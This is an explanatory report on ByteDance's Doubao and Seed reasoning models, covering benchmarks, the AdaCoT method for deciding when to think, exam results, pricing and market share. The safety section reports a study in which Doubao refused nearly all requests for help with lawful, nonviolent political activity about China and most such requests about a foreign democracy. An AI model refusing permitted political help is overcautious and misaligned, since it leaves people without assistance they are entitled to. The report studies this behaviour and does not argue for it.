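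Codeforces pass@8 counts a problem as solved if any of eight attempts succeeds. The average for a single attempt was 36.3%, which is closer to what a user would get from asking once. R1's published SWE-bench score was higher than Seed-Thinking-v1.5's, but R1 scored 46.2%, just below Seed-Thinking-v1.5, when ByteDance ran it in its own test environment. ByteDance attributes much of the lead on ARC-AGI to the logic puzzles in the training data, so that lead may be weaker evidence of general reasoning than VentureBeat's coverage suggested.

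Seed-Thinking-v1.5 did worst on SimpleQA, where R1 answered more than twice as many questions correctly. ByteDance says this is because SimpleQA tests memory, which depends more on a model's size than on its reasoning. That seems right, since R1 has over three times as many total parameters. Seed-Thinking-v1.5 therefore needs a search tool to answer users' questions about obscure facts.

### An 8% advantage, described three ways

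ByteDance also had people compare the model with R1 on tasks such as creative writing, and reported an advantage of 8%. *Seed1.5-Thinking* describes the 8% inconsistently. Its abstract says that the model surpasses R1 "by 8% in win rate". The introduction reports an "8.0% overall rise in users' positive feedback", although the raters were a panel of experts. The results section gives "an overall win ratio of 8.0%", which would literally mean that R1 won 92% of the time.

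The figure most likely means that wins exceeded losses by 8 percentage points, or 54% to 46%, since the raters recorded each session as a win or a loss. Raters would need to record about 600 sessions to be reasonably sure that such a margin was not luck, and ByteDance did not publish how many they recorded.

### Outside tests and the vision model

The most favourable independent result came from a University of Hong Kong test of 36 models in Chinese. *Evaluating the Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models in Chinese-language Contexts* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) ranked "Doubao 1.5 Pro (Thinking)" first with 93 points, ahead of GPT-5 in its automatic mode with 91.5 and o3 with 91. About 90% of the questions were new or heavily adapted, so the models are unlikely to have memorised them. The 38 postgraduate students who marked the answers scored coherence and conciseness as well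 as accuracy, and some questions concerned ethical dilemmas with no agreed answer, so a lead of 1.5 points is not much. GPT-5 also lost points because its automatic mode sometimes answered hard questions without reasoning.

Thinking added little to Doubao's score. The standard model came fourth with 90.5 and beat the thinking version by a point on basic logic. The thinking version scored higher overall because it did better on questions that required outside knowledge or judgement.

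In May 2025 ByteDance added vision. *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a model in which a 532-million-parameter network turns images and video frames into tokens for a language model with 20 billion active parameters. Volcano Engine sold it as Doubao-1.5-thinking-vision-pro. ByteDance claimed the best published result on 38 of 60 public benchmarks: 21 of 34 for images, 14 of 19 for video, and 3 of 7 for operating computer and phone interfaces. ByteDance chose the benchmarks, so the total is less informative than the breakdown, which suggests that the model was strongest on video.

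A later Hong Kong study, *Evaluation of Advanced AI Reasoning Capabilities in Chinese-Language Contexts* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2025), gives some outside support for the vision claim, but its mathematics results are much less flattering. It tested 37 models released up to September 2025. Doubao 1.5 Pro (Thinking) scored 85 on questions that combined text and images, joint fourth and the best of any Chinese model. The April product accepted only text, according to OhMyGPT's listing, so the researchers probably tested the vision model or a later version under the same name.

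On Olympiad problems it scored 20, level with R1 in joint 17th place. GPT-5 (Thinking) led with 48, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 44, while the best Chinese models scored 28. GPT-5 was newer, but ByteDance had already compared its model with Gemini 2.5 Pro in April, when the gap on AIME 2024 was only about 5 points. The gap was probably wider on the Olympiad problems because the two tests are marked differently. Each AIME answer is a single whole number, which is also what ByteDance's verifiers were good at checking. The Hong Kong markers, all with Olympiad training, read the whole solution and graded the argument for correctness, coherence and originality.

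## Doubao-Seed-1.6: thinking only when needed, June 2025 and after

Reasoning models like Seed-Thinking-v1.5 write a chain of thought before every answer, even to "What is 1+1?", and customers wait and pay for those tokens. ByteDance designed its next release partly to avoid that waste. On 11 June 2025 Volcano Engine released three models, which Yicai Global (2025) lists as Doubao-Seed-1.6, Doubao-Seed-1.6-thinking and Doubao-Seed-1.6-flash. Seed-1.6 can automatically turn its chain of thought on or off for each prompt. The thinking version is for hard problems in mathematics, code and logic, and flash is a faster model for jobs like customer service.

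According to ByteDance Seed's *Introduction to Techniques Used in Seed1.6* (2025), the base model has 230 billion parameters and uses 23 billion of them for each token, slightly more than Seed-Thinking-v1.5. ByteDance pre-trained the model in three stages, starting with text alone, such as web pages, books, papers and code. It then added images and raised the share of academic subjects, code and reasoning. Finally, it trained the model on longer and longer texts, extending the context window from 32,000 tokens to 256,000, or about 192,000 English words.

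ByteDance trained the thinking version much like Seed-Thinking-v1.5, but with more data and computing power. It also used parallel decoding, which lets the model generate more thinking tokens before it answers, without further training. This raised the model's BeyondAIME score by 8 points.

### How AdaCoT works

The method that lets Seed-1.6 choose when to think is called AdaCoT (adaptive chain of thought). In *AdaCoT*, Lou, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested it on an internal ByteDance model with 150 billion parameters, 15 billion of them active, so their results don't describe Seed-1.6. Before Seed-1.6, Volcano Engine already offered a version of Doubao-1.5-thinking-pro trained with AdaCoT.

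First, a smaller model labels each training prompt according to whether it needs a chain of thought, following written principles about complexity, subject and depth of reasoning. ByteDance then fine-tunes the main model on examples that each have a thinking section followed by an answer. The thinking section contains the full reasoning if the prompt needs it and is empty otherwise. The first token in that section therefore determines whether the model reasons, because it either begins the reasoning or closes the section.

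Reinforcement learning then refines the decision, using the reward

R = R_base − α₁P_miss − α₂P_over − γP_fmt

R_base scores the quality of the answer. Each P is 1 if the model makes a certain mistake and 0 if it doesn't. P_miss applies when the model skips reasoning that the prompt needs, P_over when it reasons unnecessarily, and P_fmt when it breaks the format. The numbers α₁, α₂ and γ set the size of the penalties.

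Suppose the prompt "What is 1+1?" is labelled as needing no reasoning, a right answer has a base score of 1, and α₂ = 0.3. The model scores 1 if it answers correctly straight away, but 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 if it reasons first, so training pushes it towards answering directly. The model can still learn to reason on a prompt with this label if reasoning raises the expected base score by more than 0.3. For example, if it answers a prompt correctly half the time without reasoning and every time with it, answering directly scores 0.5 on average and reasoning scores 0.7.

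Before this stage, the model went through RL on mathematics, which could destroy its ability to choose whether to reason. Almost every mathematics problem benefits from reasoning, so training kept rewarding the token that begins it, and the model started reasoning before almost every answer. On 1,000 everyday prompts, about half of which needed reasoning, it chose correctly only 50.6% of the time.

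Lou and colleagues fixed this by leaving that one token out of the loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce. The model still learned how to reason from the rest of each answer, but the mathematics problems no longer directly trained its decision to start thinking. With this masking, accuracy was 81.3%, measured as agreement with labels that were based on ByteDance's principles and then checked by people. This doesn't measure whether thinking would have improved each answer.

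### What the savings cost

Changing the penalties changes how often the model thinks. Lou and colleagues trained four versions and compared their average scores on 15 benchmarks with those of models that never or always think.

| α₁ (skipping needed reasoning) | α₂ (unneeded reasoning) | Prompts with thinking | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never thinks | | 0% | 47.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 43.1% | 59.7% |
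| 0.2 | 0.3 | 53.3% | 62.8% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 65.4% | 64.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 67.7% | 64.4% |
| Always thinks | | 100% | 65.0% |

The version with α₁ = 0.2 lost 2.2 points and skipped thinking on almost half the prompts. Thinking on a random 53.3% of prompts would give an average score of about 57%, so choosing which prompts to think on added about 6 points.

The losses were larger on some tests, however. On KOR-Bench, which tests reasoning with unfamiliar rules, the same version scored 52.1%, against 62.8% for the model that always thinks. On SysBench it thought only 4% of the time and scored 55.5%, against 62.4%. SysBench tests whether a model follows a system message, the standing instructions that a company gives its chatbot, so this loss could matter to businesses. (The appendix to *AdaCoT* wrongly describes SysBench as a test about computer systems.) A customer can avoid these losses by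 instructing the model always to think, which raised this version's average to 65.3%.

The reductions were much larger on real traffic, where most questions are easier than benchmark questions. The α₁ = 0.2 version thought before answering 3.2% of prompts from phones and 12.5% from PCs, and its responses were about 70% shorter than those of the model that always thinks. But Lou and colleagues give no quality scores for this traffic, so it is unclear whether users got worse answers.

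Seed-1.6 seems to think more readily than the four versions in the table, which thought before only 27% to 58% of MMLU-Pro questions. ByteDance Seed reports that Seed-1.6 thought before 70% of them, compared with 37% on MMLU, an easier broad multiple-choice test, and 90–100% on AIME and BeyondAIME. ByteDance's account omits Seed-1.6's penalties, but the company apparently chose to trade some of the savings for better answers. Customers can also turn thinking on or off for every prompt.

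### The exam results

ByteDance Seed tested the thinking version on two university entrance exams. One was China's Gaokao, which covers Chinese, mathematics, English and three other subjects and is scored out of 750. ByteDance used the June 2025 papers from Shandong province and compared its model with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3 and an updated DeepSeek R1. Seed-1.6-thinking came first in the humanities with 683 points and second in the sciences with 648. Both scores were above past admission thresholds at most of the elite Chinese universities in Project 985.

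The questions were only days old when the model came out, so they are unlikely to have been in its training data. Two experienced exam markers graded the open-ended answers without knowing which model had written them. These conditions are better than those of most company benchmarks, but ByteDance ran the test and chose the competitors. It gave R1 only the text of the questions, while the other models also received the images, so R1's total is not comparable with theirs. It also assumed full marks for every model in English listening, which makes all the totals look better but doesn't change their order.

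The science result depended partly on image quality. ByteDance had used unofficial copies of the exam papers with blurry diagrams, and most models did badly in chemistry and biology. When it found clearer images and repeated those two subjects, Seed-1.6-thinking's science total rose to 676. ByteDance reports a new total only for its own model, so it's unclear whether the model would have moved up from second place. The company credits the gain to reasoning over text and images together, but the clearer diagrams alone may explain it.

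JEE Advanced is the second-stage entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. ByteDance gave the models images of the questions and ran each one five times. It concluded that both Seed-1.6-thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro would have been among India's top ten candidates, who scored between 317 and 332. Seed-1.6-thinking got every mathematics question right in all five rounds, while Gemini did especially well in physics and chemistry.

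All the JEE questions had answers that a computer could mark. The previous model's Olympiad results in Hong Kong suggest that perfect marks on such questions are weak evidence of how well Seed-1.6-thinking writes proofs.

### Was it 63% cheaper?

ByteDance advertised Seed-1.6 at 2.6 yuan per million tokens. According to The Standard, the company claimed this was 63% less than the 7 yuan for Doubao 1.5 and DeepSeek R1. Both prices appear to blend input and output rates.

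*使用成本降至三分之一* (Zhou, 2025) lists Seed-1.6's prices as 0.8 yuan for input and 8 yuan for output, for inputs of up to 32,000 tokens. ByteDance's figure of 2.6 yuan fits a mix of three input tokens to one output token ((3 × 0.8 + 8) / 4 = 2.6). The same mix costs 7 yuan at Doubao-1.5-thinking-pro's prices of 4 and 16 yuan. The standard Doubao-1.5-pro was cheaper than both of these models.

| Model | Input, yuan per million tokens | Output | Three parts input, one part output |
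|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-1.5-thinking-pro | 4 | 16 | 7.0 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6, up to 32,000 input tokens | 0.8 | 8 | 2.6 |
| Doubao-1.5-pro-32k | 0.8 | 2 | 1.1 |

The 63% cut is correct relative to ByteDance's previous reasoning model, but Yicai Global described it too broadly as a cut from "Doubao 1.5". For a customer moving from the standard Doubao-1.5-pro, the blended price more than doubled. Summarising a 10,000-token document in 1,000 tokens cost 0.016 yuan on Seed-1.6 without thinking, against 0.01 yuan on Doubao-1.5-pro. ByteDance presented the single price for thinking and non-thinking use as the removal of a premium, but it also meant customers did not get a lower rate for turning thinking off.

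The saving over Doubao-1.5-thinking-pro also depends on the mix of input and output tokens, because input became 80% cheaper and output 50% cheaper. A hard question is often short but leads to a long chain of thought, so most of the cost is output. A request with 500 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens would cost about 51% less.

OhMyGPT's *ark-doubao-seed-1.6-250615* lists 1.2 yuan for input and 16 yuan for output when the input is between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, and 2.4 and 24 yuan for longer inputs. Output was therefore no cheaper than on Doubao-1.5-thinking-pro for inputs over 32,000 tokens. OhMyGPT also lists an output price of 2 yuan for short inputs. *doubao-seed-1.8 对话模型*, an unofficial copy of Volcano Engine's documentation for the next model, has the same prices and limits the 2-yuan rate to answers of at most 200 tokens.

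Flash, the cheap option, cost 0.15 yuan for input and 1.5 yuan for output after an update in July, according to Zhang (2025) in *ByteDance's Volcano Engine Supercharges AI Offerings With Major Model Upgrades*.

### Four thinking lengths and half the market

AdaCoT decides only whether the model should reason before answering, and Lou and colleagues had named adjustable reasoning length as a next step. Volcano Engine added adjustable length to Seed-1.6 on 16 October 2025, letting customers choose minimal, low, medium or high. The company's reason, reported in datayuan (2025), *火山引擎发布豆包系列模型升级,披露日均tokens超30万亿*, was that thinking improved results by 31% on average, but businesses used it only 18% of the time because of the delay and cost.

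ByteDance said the low setting produced 77.5% fewer output tokens than the old thinking mode and cut thinking time by 84.6%, with no loss of quality. datayuan's article, which reads like a press release, doesn't name the tests. If the claim holds for ordinary business tasks, most of the old mode's thinking on them was unnecessary, even after training meant to prevent overthinking.

The same upgrade included Seed-1.6-lite, a smaller model that ByteDance said beat Doubao-1.5-pro by 14% on business tasks and cost 53.3% less. Unlike Seed-1.6, it gave customers who didn't need long reasoning a cheaper successor to Doubao-1.5-pro. Volcano Engine also launched a router that picks a model for each request from a set that includes models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot.

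Daily use of Doubao models rose from 16.4 trillion tokens in May 2025 to over 30 trillion by the end of September. Token use is an imperfect measure of demand, because a reasoning model can use thousands of tokens on a question that an older model answered in a hundred.

The research firm IDC put Volcano Engine's share of China's public-cloud market for language models at 49.2% in the first half of 2025. An AI-generated summary in Caixin's *ByteDance Pulls Ahead in China’s AI Cloud Race* (2025) puts Alibaba second with 27% and Baidu third with 6.8%. The market excludes models that companies run on their own servers, a common way to use open-weight models like DeepSeek's. Neither article specifies whether IDC counted tokens or revenue, and a company with low prices could have a much larger share of tokens than of revenue.

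### Safety and political refusals

ByteDance disclosed far less about safety than about mathematics. Its technical report on Seed-Thinking-v1.5 lists safety data in the training material and claims that the model produces less harmful output, but the results table has no safety benchmark. ByteDance Seed's account of Seed-1.6 doesn't discuss safety.

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, outside researchers Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested Doubao with 216 requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity. A third concerned China, a third a foreign democracy and a third a fictional place, with only the city names and the word for the government changed. Doubao refused 71 of the 72 requests about China (98.6%) and 44 of the 72 about a foreign democracy (61.1%).

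Because the requests were otherwise identical, general caution can't explain the 37.5-point gap. But Doubao also refused most of the foreign requests, so it seems to be cautious about political activity anywhere and more so about China. Across the Chinese models, Liu and colleagues found that requests to organise people drew more refusals than requests to express an opinion, even when the activity was peaceful and supported the government. The overall difference they estimated between Chinese and American models was not statistically significant, and it disappeared when they left out GPT-4o and Gemini.

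The paper lists "Doubao" without a version. Most of the other models it lists date from 2026, so this was probably a later model than Seed-1.6. It is also hard to tell how many refusals came from the model itself. Chinese rules require providers to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability, and a provider can do this through training or a separate filter. The unofficial copy of the Seed 1.8 documentation includes "sensitive word" among the reasons an answer can end, which suggests that Volcano Engine uses a filter as well. Changes to such a filter could affect the answers customers get even if the model stayed the same.

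Refusing political requests is also different from refusing dangerous ones. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* covers a wider range of risks for Seed-1.6's successor and six other models. It found that a model's safety varied with the language, the type of input and the test method, so a refusal rate measured under one set of conditions is a poor guide to safety under others.

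### Later models

ByteDance released Doubao 1.8, which focuses on agents and multimodal tasks, on 18 December 2025, according to Pandaily's *Volcano Engine Releases Doubao Large Model 1.8* (2025). Seed 2.0 followed in February 2026 and Doubao 2.1 on 23 June. Huanqiu's *Seedance 2.5将于7月上线,服务具身智能、工业制造等产业场景* (2026) reports ByteDance's claim that 2.1 Pro beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on several tests and worked on a chip design task for nearly 18 hours. By then daily use had passed 180 trillion tokens.
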